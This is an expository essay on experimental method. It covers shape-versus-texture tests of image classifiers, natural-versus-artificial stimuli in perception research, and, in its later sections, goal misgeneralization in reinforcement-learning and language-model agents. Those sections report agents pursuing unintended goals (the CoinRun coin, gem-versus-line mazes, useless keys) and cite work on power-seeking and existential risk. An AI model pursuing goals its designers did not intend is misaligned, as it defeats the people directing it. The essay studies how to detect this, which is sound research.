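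The new edits also do not fully separate shape from texture. Blur softens contours as well as surfaces. As measured by Burgert and colleagues, it left 66% of the contour structure, compared with 80% for their edge-preserving filter, so some of the accuracy lost under blur may be due to lost shape. Distortion probably leaves more local shape intact than a 6 × 6 shuffle does, since a warped cat still has ears attached to a head. Distortion greatly reduced two standard measures of contour similarity, but Jiang and colleagues themselves show that moving a picture sideways by five pixels also reduces these measures, without changing the object's shape.

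The index depends on features that the researchers chose by hand, and a network may use others. The index also misses some changes because J is a ratio. If an edit halved every feature, both spreads would fall to a quarter, J would stay the same, and the index would be zero. Blur weakens fine patterns in all the pictures, so a heavy blur might get a low index and be matched with a mild distortion. This mismatch would make networks look more reliant on texture than they are.

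The measure may also be overfitted, since the researchers fitted it to the same 800 pictures that they then edited, using up to 512 dimensions. Some of the original separability may come from quirks of those pictures, which any edit could disturb. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, so the choice of formula is less of a concern, but the results still depend on the chosen pictures.

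Two edits can remove the same amount of information but produce pictures that differ from a network's training pictures to different degrees. The index does not measure this difference, and neither study retrained its networks on the edited pictures to see how much accuracy they would recover. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusions apply only to the edits, networks, pictures and features they used.

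### Which results conflict?

The original conflict test measures cue preference, while the removal tests by Burgert and Jiang measure cue reliance. A network can classify by texture when the cues conflict and still rely more on shape in ordinary photographs. Suppose that in an ordinary photograph, shape adds 4 to the log-odds of the correct class and texture adds 3. Removing shape lowers the probability of the correct class to 95%, and removing texture lowers it to 98%, so the network relies slightly more on shape. If style transfer then spreads a conflicting texture over the background and doubles texture's contribution to 6, the log-odds favor the texture's class by 2, and the network assigns that class a probability of 88%.

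Geirhos and colleagues found that ResNet-50 usually follows texture, and Burgert and colleagues found that it loses most accuracy without local shape. These findings are compatible with each other and with its equal scores on REFINED-BIAS, because a network may be able to recognise either cue alone, follow texture when the two disagree, and lose accuracy when a picture is cut into pieces. The results do contradict the broader claim that CNNs recognise objects by texture and can make little use of shape.

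Burgert's and Jiang's conclusions conflict, since both concern how much CNNs rely on each cue when classifying ordinary photographs, but their measurements disagree less. In both studies, ResNet-50 lost slightly or moderately more accuracy on images without texture than on images with disrupted global shape. The large effect in Burgert's study came from disrupting local shape with the 6 × 6 shuffle, which Jiang's study did not use.

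Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a small contour that repeats across a surface is part of the texture. One of their textures is a picture of many bottles side by side. Burgert and colleagues could call such a repeated contour local shape. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, attributes much of the conflict in the literature to differences in method. The accompanying paper, *Position*, reports that standard CNNs consistently favor texture over global shape when the two conflict, and that apparent evidence of shape use usually reflects the use of local fragments.

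Kayyam also argues that more data or different training will not solve the problem, and that networks need new architectures to use global shape. The evidence for this is mixed. Modern training greatly improved ResNet-50's accuracy on shuffled pictures without changing its architecture, but a network does not need global shape to classify those pictures. The anagram test is more relevant. Training on repainted photographs hardly helped CNNs on that test, but vision transformers trained in different ways had very different scores.

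To test the conflict between the removal studies more directly, researchers could run the same networks on pictures altered by each of the four edits (shuffling, warping, edge-preserving smoothing and blur) at several matched strengths, then retrain copies of each network on the edited pictures. If the drop in accuracy from shuffling mostly disappeared after retraining, the original drop would have been largely a response to unfamiliar seams. If it remained, shuffling would have removed information that the networks need.

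## Natural and artificial stimuli in the study of perception

Researchers who study perception in people and animals were arguing about unnatural test inputs long before anyone tested a model on an image of a cat with elephant skin. Some want to test observers with scenes like those they normally see. Others prefer artificial patterns that they can control exactly, such as spots, bars and gratings (evenly spaced light and dark stripes).

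### The case for natural stimuli

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the 1940s and 1950s that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people, an approach he called representative design. Researchers may learn a lot about people in general from an experiment with a thousand participants and one specially built scene, but little about other scenes. In a study of how people judge size, an experimenter interrupted a student during her ordinary activities and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at.

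Brunswik also objected to varying each cue independently. Cues are correlated in the world, and perception may depend on those correlations. An experiment that removes these correlations shows how people respond to combinations of cues they rarely meet.

James Gibson, who founded the ecological approach to perception, had a related objection to experiments that hold a volunteer's head still while a pattern flashes on a screen. People normally see while moving around, and the way surfaces shift relative to one another gives them information about distance and shape. Volunteers in these experiments get almost none of this information.

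In neuroscience, the debate has centred on V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In *A natural approach to studying vision*, Felsen and Dan (2005) point out that most ideas about sensory processing came from experiments with simple stimuli, and argue that natural stimuli are vital for further progress. Bruno Olshausen and David Field went further that year, questioning how well anyone understood V1. In his lecture slides, Olshausen lists biased stimuli as one of five problems with the current view of V1, along with biased sampling of neurons and biased theories.

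Some experiments support these critics. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* (Felsen, Touryan and colleagues, 2005) compared V1 neurons' responses to natural scenes and random patterns. Complex cells, which tolerate small shifts in a pattern's position, were more sensitive to features in natural scenes than in random patterns, but simple cells were not. The difference came from the images' phase structure, the way their light and dark waves line up to form features such as edges.

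*Context Matters* reports that the stimulus could explain, on average, only 4% of the activity of macaque V1 neurons for films of natural scenes, 8% for moving bars and 11% for gratings. The paper attributes the rest to the influence of the network around each neuron, which a better choice of stimulus would not remove.

*Encoding of naturalistic optic flow by motion sensitive neurons of nucleus rotundus* found that, in zebra finches, neurons' responses to artificial motion did not predict their responses to naturalistic motion. This evidence is weaker because the study had no single measure of the naturalistic responses and looked for patterns in plots instead.

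### The case for artificial stimuli

*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) argues that natural images are too hard to interpret to be useful for working out what V1 neurons do. Its main reason is that the statistics of natural images are complex and poorly understood, which makes it hard to design a well-controlled experiment with them. Correlations within the images are another problem.

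A common way to study a neuron is reverse correlation, in which researchers show many images and average the ones that made the neuron fire. Suppose a neuron responds to the brightness of point A and ignores its neighbour, point B. If the two points have a correlation of ρ across the images, then their average brightness just before the neuron fires, measured relative to the overall mean, is in the ratio

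A : B = 1 : ρ

With random noise, ρ is 0 and the neuron seems to respond only to A. In natural images, ρ might be 0.9, and the neuron seems to respond to B almost as much as to A. A researcher who knows that the neuron adds up weighted brightness values can correct for this. Without that knowledge, the correction relies on an assumption about how the neuron works, which is what the researcher wants to discover.

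Rust and Movshon also defend the record of artificial stimuli. The early standard model of a simple cell was

firing rate = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where each x is the brightness at one point and each w is a weight. For a complex cell, the model squared two such sums and added them. Researchers later found several ways in which these models fail. For example, a pattern that produces no response by itself can reduce the response to another pattern, and neurons adapt to high contrast. According to Rust and Movshon, researchers made all of these discoveries with artificial stimuli.

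Rust and Movshon therefore argue that models predict responses to natural scenes so badly because researchers mostly fitted versions of the early model, which left out mechanisms already known to exist. They add that nobody had found a V1 response to natural stimuli that the updated model could not capture. However, they acknowledge that nobody could yet fit the whole updated model to an individual cell, which weakens this point.

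Natural stimuli can also contain too little variation in the feature of interest. *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* describes an attempt to find the scale at which retinal cells combine light from neighbouring points. The researchers smoothed images by different amounts before giving them to a model of the cell, and checked how well the model predicted the cell's activity. Fine smoothing affected the predictions for random noise but made little difference for a natural film, because the film had little fine detail to lose. The film result therefore did not mean that the cells were insensitive to fine detail.

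### Common ground

Rust and Movshon accept that researchers should ultimately test any model against natural scenes. They also accept natural images for exploratory work, especially in higher areas of the brain, where researchers may not know what patterns a neuron responds to. They think it would be foolish to design artificial stimuli without considering the structure of natural ones.

At a symposium described in the Vision Sciences Society's *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology* (2016), Johannes Burge, a supporter of natural stimuli, credited artificial stimuli with enormous progress. But he said that many models that account very well for artificial stimuli generalise poorly to natural ones. His own models of depth and motion perception, built from natural stimuli, also predicted how people performed with classic artificial ones. He presented the two kinds of study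 as complementary.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about which stimuli to use at each stage of research. A representative sample of photographs can show how accurately a model predicts a neuron's response to ordinary scenes, but usually not which of several correlated features the neuron uses. Gratings can show that a neuron prefers vertical stripes, but not how much that preference contributes to its response to a forest.

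### Tinbergen's dummies

Biologists have successfully used very crude artificial stimuli to study animal behaviour. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) describes experiments on the three-spined stickleback, whose males develop a red belly in spring. Tinbergen and his colleagues placed model fish in the territories of more than 20 males. The males attacked models with a red belly much more than models without one, even when the red model was crude and the other was realistic.

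Males also responded to a model's posture. They fought it when the researchers held it head down and courted it when it was head up. The model's strangeness cannot explain the difference, because it was the same object both times.

Some of the experiments Tinbergen reviews are minimal edits to living animals. Male flickers, a kind of woodpecker, have a black "moustache" that females lack. G. K. Noble glued black feathers to a female's face, and her own mate attacked her. When Noble removed the feathers, the male accepted her again, so the attack was not due to a lasting effect of handling her. Tinbergen had little doubt that the moustache strongly influences males, but he thought the experiment was worth repeating and extending.

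Tinbergen's most famous experiment concerned herring gulls. The adults have a yellow beak with a red patch, and chicks peck at the patch to beg for food. Friedrich Goethe had already offered newly hatched chicks two stuffed heads, one with the natural patch and one with the patch painted yellow. Two of the chicks pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the other head. This did not show whether the patch had to be red or only had to stand out, so Tinbergen made cardboard heads with yellow beaks and patches of various colours.

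*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports that in the original data, the chicks pecked more at the black patch, although many accounts cite the result as a preference for red. Tinbergen later blamed his method, because he had shown the red model more often than any other, and he adjusted the data to allow for this. Still later, he described an experiment he had never carried out, in which all the models appeared equally often.

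Such a design can reverse the measured preference. Suppose a chick pecks 10 times when it first sees red and 8 times when it first sees black, and pecks a fifth less at each further showing of the same model. If the experimenter shows red eight times and black twice, the chick averages 5.2 pecks per showing for red and 7.2 for black.

Tinbergen's explanation was plausible, but the adjusted figures were not independent evidence for it, because the adjustment assumed it was right. Machteld (2013), a former student of Carel ten Cate, recounts in a blog post that the original data sheets and models stayed in Leiden, where ten Cate noticed the discrepancies. In an essay on the case, ten Cate traces how Tinbergen's descriptions became less faithful to the data over the years, and considers whether Tinbergen's expectations influenced them.

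Ten Cate and his students then ran both experiments with replicas of the models. When they showed red more often, it was again not the favourite. When they showed every model equally often, red came first and the ranking of the others did not change. The chicks had lost interest disproportionately in the red model when they saw it more often, so novelty unexpectedly favoured the other models. Tinbergen's guess was right, although his experiment had not established it.

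The paint could also have changed both hue and brightness. Delius and Thompson found in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks* that the chicks' preferences among colours depend on brightness, so comparing two patches that differ in both does not isolate the effect of hue.

### Supernormal stimuli

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial stimulus that produces a stronger response than the natural one. In 1950, Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that herring gull chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near the tip than at a model of their parent's head. Because of their result, Hailman later included an extremely long, thin bill in his tests in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*.

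Two studies give milder examples. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* reports that chicks pecked more at a red beak with a black tip, which adults have in winter, than at the plain red beak adults have in the breeding season. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that gull chicks pecked more when the spot was larger, within the range of sizes found in real parents.

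These results count against the idea that strangeness only weakens responses. Suppose an animal's response depends on two features, a and b, measured in standard deviations from their averages in nature:

response = 10 + 4a + 0b

| Stimulus | a | b | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average natural beak | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Beak with a large red patch | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Dummy with an exaggerated patch | 5 | 0 | 30 |
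| Dummy with an odd head shape | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Dummy with a tiny patch | −5 | 0 | 0 (the sum is negative) |

All three dummies are equally far from the average if the features are uncorrelated, but one triples the response, one leaves it unchanged and one eliminates it. The effect depends on the direction in which a stimulus differs from the average. Natural selection could not correct the response to a giant patch because no parent had one, much as training does not constrain a network's output for a red triangle.

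A strong response to a supernormal stimulus is good evidence that the animal is sensitive to some feature of it. But the size of the response may greatly exaggerate how much that feature matters among real beaks, where the feature varies little. The rod also differs from a beak in several ways, so its effect does not show which difference caused the response.

### Realistic stimuli under experimental control

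Many vision researchers now look for stimuli that are both realistic and controllable. At the symposium, David Brainard recommended computer graphics that simulate the physics of light. The researcher can change an object's surface or the lamp above it, and the software computes every resulting change in the image. This is a latent-level edit to a causal model that the researcher knows from having written it.

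Roland Fleming argued that some questions need realistic stimuli. Researchers cannot find out what makes honey look runny by showing people gratings, because gratings do not look runny. Jenny Read, who studies depth perception in praying mantises, needs stimuli realistic enough to make the insects strike. But some of her clearest tests would use images that could never occur in nature, such as those in which a point is bright for one eye and dark for the other. She admitted that a compromise between the two can be realistic enough to introduce confounds but too artificial to represent normal vision.

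Another approach is to pair a realistic image with a control that shares its simpler properties. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* pairs synthetic textures that have many of the statistics of natural ones with noise images that have the same mixture of orientations and stripe widths but scrambled phases. On average, V1 neurons fire equally to both, while neurons in V2, the next area, fire more to the textures. The extra response in V2 must depend on structure that the scrambling destroyed.

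Researchers can also make controlled changes to photographs. *Line drawings as a tool to probe edge sensitivity in natural scenes* describes an experiment in which people traced the edges they could see in natural scenes with six kinds of added visual noise. The researchers had used the same noise in an earlier experiment with a more traditional design, so they could check whether the two methods agreed.

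### Images synthesised for neurons

In areas beyond V1, neurons can be so selective that simple patterns and random noise rarely make them fire. Victor (2026) explains in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli* that noise covers the space of possible images broadly but almost never produces an image that drives a selective neuron. Natural images are more likely to fall in the small region of that space where the neuron responds.

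Researchers can also use image-generating software to find that region. In one method, they fit a network model to a neuron's responses, then adjust an image until the model predicts very strong firing. In another, they show an animal many generated images, keep the ones that make the neuron fire most, and generate variations of those. Victor cites experiments from 2019 in which the resulting images drove neurons in two higher areas, V4 and inferotemporal cortex, more strongly than natural images did. The images had recognisable, naturalistic features but showed nothing people could name.

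Like the gull's rod, these images show what drives a response most strongly, which may differ from what the neuron usually responds to. They are also demanding tests of models, because a model fitted to photographs has to predict activity outside the range that photographs produce. Victor reports that such tests have revealed substantial differences between V4 neurons and network models of them.

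Victor thinks that the two camps share the goal of describing a system's behaviour over a wide range of inputs while engaging its normal mechanisms. He speculates that natural images will eventually prove mathematically simpler than they seem, which would make them easier to use as controlled stimuli. Images that match only the power spectrum of natural scenes do not look natural.

### Networks as models of human vision

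The debate has since moved to whether neural networks are good models of human vision. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of experiment. In controlled experiments, researchers change chosen features to test a hypothesis. In prediction-based experiments, they score how well a network predicts behaviour or brain activity over a varied set of images. Claims that networks are the best models of vision rest largely on prediction-based experiments.

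Their main example is Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks that rates networks by how similar their object recognition is to the brain's. One of its data sets came from an experiment that compared photographs with line drawings to test the role of shape. Brain-Score averages over these conditions, which removes the information about shape.

A network can get a high score even if it and the brain use different features. Suppose a brain area responds only to shape and a network only to texture, and the two features are correlated at 0.9 across a set of photographs. The network's output then also correlates at 0.9 with the brain's response and explains 0.9² = 81% of its variance. If shape and texture varied independently across the stimuli, the network's output would explain none of the variance.

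Bowers and colleagues conclude that current networks account for almost no findings from psychological research on vision. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition* (2026) states the general underlying principle that data that agree with a claim are evidence for it only if the method could have shown the claim to be false.

The published replies were mixed. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agree that networks often match human accuracy while using different strategies from humans, and report that this mismatch is growing as networks become larger and more accurate. They expect better training data and learning algorithms to fix it. Other commentators objected that Bowers and colleagues had criticized the leading models without offering alternatives, and had avoided the public benchmarks that researchers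 could use to compare models.

In their response, Bowers and his co-authors object to relying on networks alone but deny that they want researchers to abandon them. They think models should aim to explain vision rather than only predict data. They also reject the common requirement that a serious model accept any image as input, which excludes many psychological theories from the comparison.

Prediction-based research can gain some of the advantages of artificial stimuli without giving up large data sets. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (Kay, Cichy and colleagues, 2026) presents brain scans of people looking at synthetic images. Earlier large data sets typically used images from one natural distribution, so a model could do well on them without being able to predict responses to other kinds of images.

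## Telling a preference from a failure to cope

Tinbergen's sticklebacks fought or courted a crude dummy fish, so they behaved in an organised way even towards a very unnatural stimulus. A trained model may instead fail to do anything sensible with an unnatural input, which is called competence breakdown. A researcher who mistakes a breakdown for a choice between cues will draw the wrong conclusion about which features the model uses.

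The difference is easiest to see in game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which didn't show what it had learned to pursue. Giving it a partner that took a wrong order did show this, because the agent still found its way past the obstacles and followed the partner, although it kept losing points.

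### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Following the wrong partner is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. One averages over possible goals R, and the other over possible devices d, which are fixed rules that turn each observation into an action:

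P(path | goal-seeking) = Σ P(path | R) × P(R)

P(path | mechanical) = Σ P(path | d) × P(d)

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the goal-seeking explanation.

The researchers tested this on artificial paths through a 20 × 20 grid. The possible goals were squares in the grid, and the devices reacted only to the type of square in front of them. The table shows the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

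| Path | Goal-seeking | Mechanical |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

In the second row, the difference of 15.9 means that the goal-seeking explanation makes the path about 8 million times as probable as the mechanical one does. For the wandering path, the mechanical explanation is slightly better. The result depends on which devices the researcher allows, since a device that had access to its own coordinates could also head for a fixed square. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in complex environments, and they did not use it for their video-game experiments.

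Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They call an agent capable if it would do the task well after tuning that is small compared with learning from scratch, such as a different prompt or brief extra training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal definition that also requires the agent to be robustly capable in the new setting.

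The two 2022 definitions can conflict. Suppose designers want an agent to reach lines, and test it in a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. The line is so thin that it disappears from the agent's low-resolution image, and the agent walks straight to the gem. This is goal misgeneralization under Langosco's definition, because a goal explains the path well and the reward is low, but it is a capability failure under Shah's, because no brief tuning would let the agent locate an object that is missing from its input.

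### The moved coin

The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so the researchers also measured how often it would have touched an invisible coin. The agent missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, which suggests that the coin had some influence. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, the agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

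Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results, and more random levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level also collected coins elsewhere. A network of this kind can therefore learn to seek coins, but these agents were newly trained, so their success does not prove that the original agent could detect a coin.

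Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why the share of such levels matters. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and running right earns less than the best possible score in only 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs right then scores at most 0.01 below the best possible average. Training that gets only within 0.02 of that average could therefore produce such an agent, though it won't necessarily do so.

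Langosco and colleagues also counted how often agents died or got stuck, but on levels like those in training. The agent also reached the end of levels where the coin had moved, which is better evidence of competence. It could still have been pursuing either of two goals, moving right or reaching the wall at the end. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, had its highest estimate just before the wall.

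Later work raises doubts about whether the agent could detect the coin at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained helper programs to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand control to an expert. A helper given the game image handed over control 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper given only the agent's internal features did so 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second helper seemed to respond to ledges instead of the coin.

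Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because a helper might fail to use information that is present but faint. If they are right, CoinRun still meets Langosco's definition, but it may not meet Shah's. Researchers could test the suggestion by briefly training the original agent on levels with moved coins and checking whether it learns to collect them in much less training than a new agent needs.

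### The gem and the line

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. In mazes where it could reach the gem without crossing the line, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). It occasionally got stuck in a corner. The obvious interpretation is that it had learned to follow colour rather than shape.

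Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent in the original test often had no red line to choose. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it. In a sample of levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time.

The researchers built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and trained more than 1,000 agents. Of 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds, most strongly favoured the yellow gem over a red line, but several competent agents had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents favoured the line. A general preference for colour over shape cannot explain this, since neither line was yellow.

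Their explanation concerns how computers store colour. An image is stored as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. The table shows which objects stand out against a black background in the two relevant channels.

| | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
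| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. If it uses only the green channel, it can detect the gem but not the red line, so it goes to the gem. If it uses only the red channel, it can detect both and may choose the line. Which channel an agent learns to use is arbitrary and can change with the random seed.

To test this, the researchers gave agents a choice between a red line and a green line. Agents that chose green also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line. The preference for green explained 56% of the variation in the preference for the gem, so something else must also affect the choice. Agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one channel, split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

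The random seed could also determine whether an agent coped at all. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and that agent was highly competent. Another did worse than moving at random when both lines were visible in only one channel.

### Why 55 to 25 may not be a preference

Suppose a researcher tests an agent in 100 unfamiliar mazes, each with a gem and a line. The agent reaches the gem first in 55, the line first in 25, and neither in 20. When only one object is present, it reaches the gem 95% of the time and the line 40% of the time.

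The agent reached the gem in 69% of the runs in which it reached an object, but an agent with no preference could produce a similar figure. If it set out for each object in 50 runs, it would on average reach the gem in 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 and the line in 50 × 0.40 = 20, so the gem would have 70% of the successes. If it also turned to the other object after a quarter of its failures, the expected counts would be about 55 for the gem, 20 for the line and 25 for neither. Chance could easily explain the remaining difference from the observed counts.

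An agent that prefers the line could still reach the gem more often than the line. If it always tried the line first and turned to the gem whenever that attempt failed, it would reach the line in 40 runs and the gem in 60 × 0.95 = 57.

In general, let q be the share of runs in which the agent sets out for the gem, and let a_G and a_L be its success rates for the gem and the line. If it never switches targets, then on average

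gem count / line count = q/(1 − q) × a_G/a_L

Here the count ratio is 55/25 = 2.2 and the ability ratio is 0.95/0.40 = 2.375. This gives q ≈ 0.48, or almost no preference. The conflict trials measure only the product of preference and ability, so the researcher needs further checks to separate the two.

The researcher has to measure a_G and a_L in single-cue trials in the same unfamiliar mazes, because success rates from the training mazes may be too high. Replacing the missing object with a neutral block would keep the number of objects the same. If both rates were 95%, the formula would give q ≈ 0.69, which would be much better evidence of a preference for the gem.

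Like the shape bias of image classifiers, the ratio of gem to line counts leaves out failures, so the researcher has to report how many runs ended at neither object. The researcher should also compare failures with one object present and with two, since having two objects may itself cause failures. One of the agents trained by Ramanauskas and Şimşek lost much of its ability when a maze contained two white lines, although it had trained on white lines.

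The number of steps an agent takes shows whether it was heading for the object it reached. In the simplified maze, trained agents took an average of 4 steps to reach an object and random agents took 96. Even random agents usually reached one before time ran out, so reaching an object is weak evidence of competence. The mean can mislead too, since an agent that gets stuck in a minority of mazes could have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4.

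An agent may also touch one object on its way to the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek treated 80% as a full preference because they found that agents heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time.

Finally, the researcher needs to vary the agents and the mazes. A hundred runs of one agent are evidence only about that agent. A claim about the training method requires agents trained with different random seeds, and a claim about colour or shape requires tests with other colours, shapes and layouts.

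### Can goals and abilities be separated?

These checks assume that a goal is distinct from the ability to achieve it, but in some cases that is doubtful. In one game that Shah and colleagues tested, an agent earned points for apples and could collect shields against monsters. They trained it in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Shah and colleagues attribute this to a misgeneralized goal of collecting shields. But one could also say that the agent had the right goal and failed to recognise that shields had become useless.

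*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a related point about agents that choose their own targets. To judge whether a target is worth pursuing, an agent must know whether and how it can reach that target, so a lack of ability can also lead it to choose the wrong one.

The distinction is clearest when an agent has separate parts for predicting what its actions will do and for evaluating the results. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that improving the agent's predictions should reduce capability failures. But better predictions could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more effectively for the wrong goal. Many agents are single networks without this division, and it is less clear what counts as their goal.

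Langosco and colleagues consider the two failures difficult to separate in image classifiers, while Shah and colleagues are willing to say that a classifier that labels any animal in snow a wolf has the goal of detecting snow. An agent's actions usually provide more evidence than a single label, because a classifier with two labels matches a given cue half the time by guessing, while an agent rarely walks straight to a gem by accident.

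*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the examples of goal misgeneralization at the time as sparse and open to interpretation. Researchers can settle some of them by repairing the suspected defect and testing the agent again. If the agent chooses the line once its image is sharp enough to show it, it chose the gem earlier because of what it could detect. If it still walks to the gem, poor vision was not the reason. When the agent is a single network, extra training may change both what it detects and what it pursues, and then the question may have no clear answer.

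### Language-model agents

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises another objection, arguing that many of the known examples depend on very simple agents. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that earned points only for opening chests, but it went out of its way to collect more keys than it could use. According to the paper, any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. Such an explanation is evidence that the model can recognize the mistake, but not that it would avoid it when acting as an agent.

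*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that moved through grids written as text. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves went towards the key. It still reached its goal in 98.9% of these runs, so the key distracted it without causing a breakdown.

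The researchers also varied the layout without changing the difficulty, by rotating or reflecting the grid or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance, so the errors were unlikely to come from a habit such as favouring one side of the grid.

Researchers trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, to test whether wrong moves came from a mistaken picture of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from confusion about the layout rather than from a different goal. Some of the matches are probably coincidences, because more than one move is optimal from many squares. The reconstructions were also rough, with about 70% of squares correct.

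Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured ability separately, much as single-cue trials do. They asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. In a separate task, models only had to estimate a block's height. From the errors in that task, the researchers simulated how tall a tower each model could have built, then calculated

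goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

A model's goal-directedness is 0.5 if its towers average 16.5 cm, halfway between the 15 cm average of random towers and the 18 cm it could have averaged. Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one.

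This rules out a simple lack of measuring skill as the explanation, but a low score does not show what the model was pursuing instead. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with careful measurement. The method also assumes that a model tries at least as hard on the small task as on the large one.

Repeated runs can show whether a model fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors into two parts:

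error = bias² + variance

If the correct answer is 10 and a model always answers 7, its average squared error is 9, all of it from bias. If it answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half, it has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. The researchers ran models at least 30 times on most questions and tasks, including coding tasks in which the models acted as agents. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance.

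High variance is a reason to doubt that a model is consistently pursuing a wrong goal, but it doesn't prove that the model has broken down. An agent that chose the gem and the line equally often, and walked straight to whichever it chose, would also have high variance. Low variance doesn't prove that a model has a goal either, since an agent that got stuck in the same corner on every run would also have low variance.
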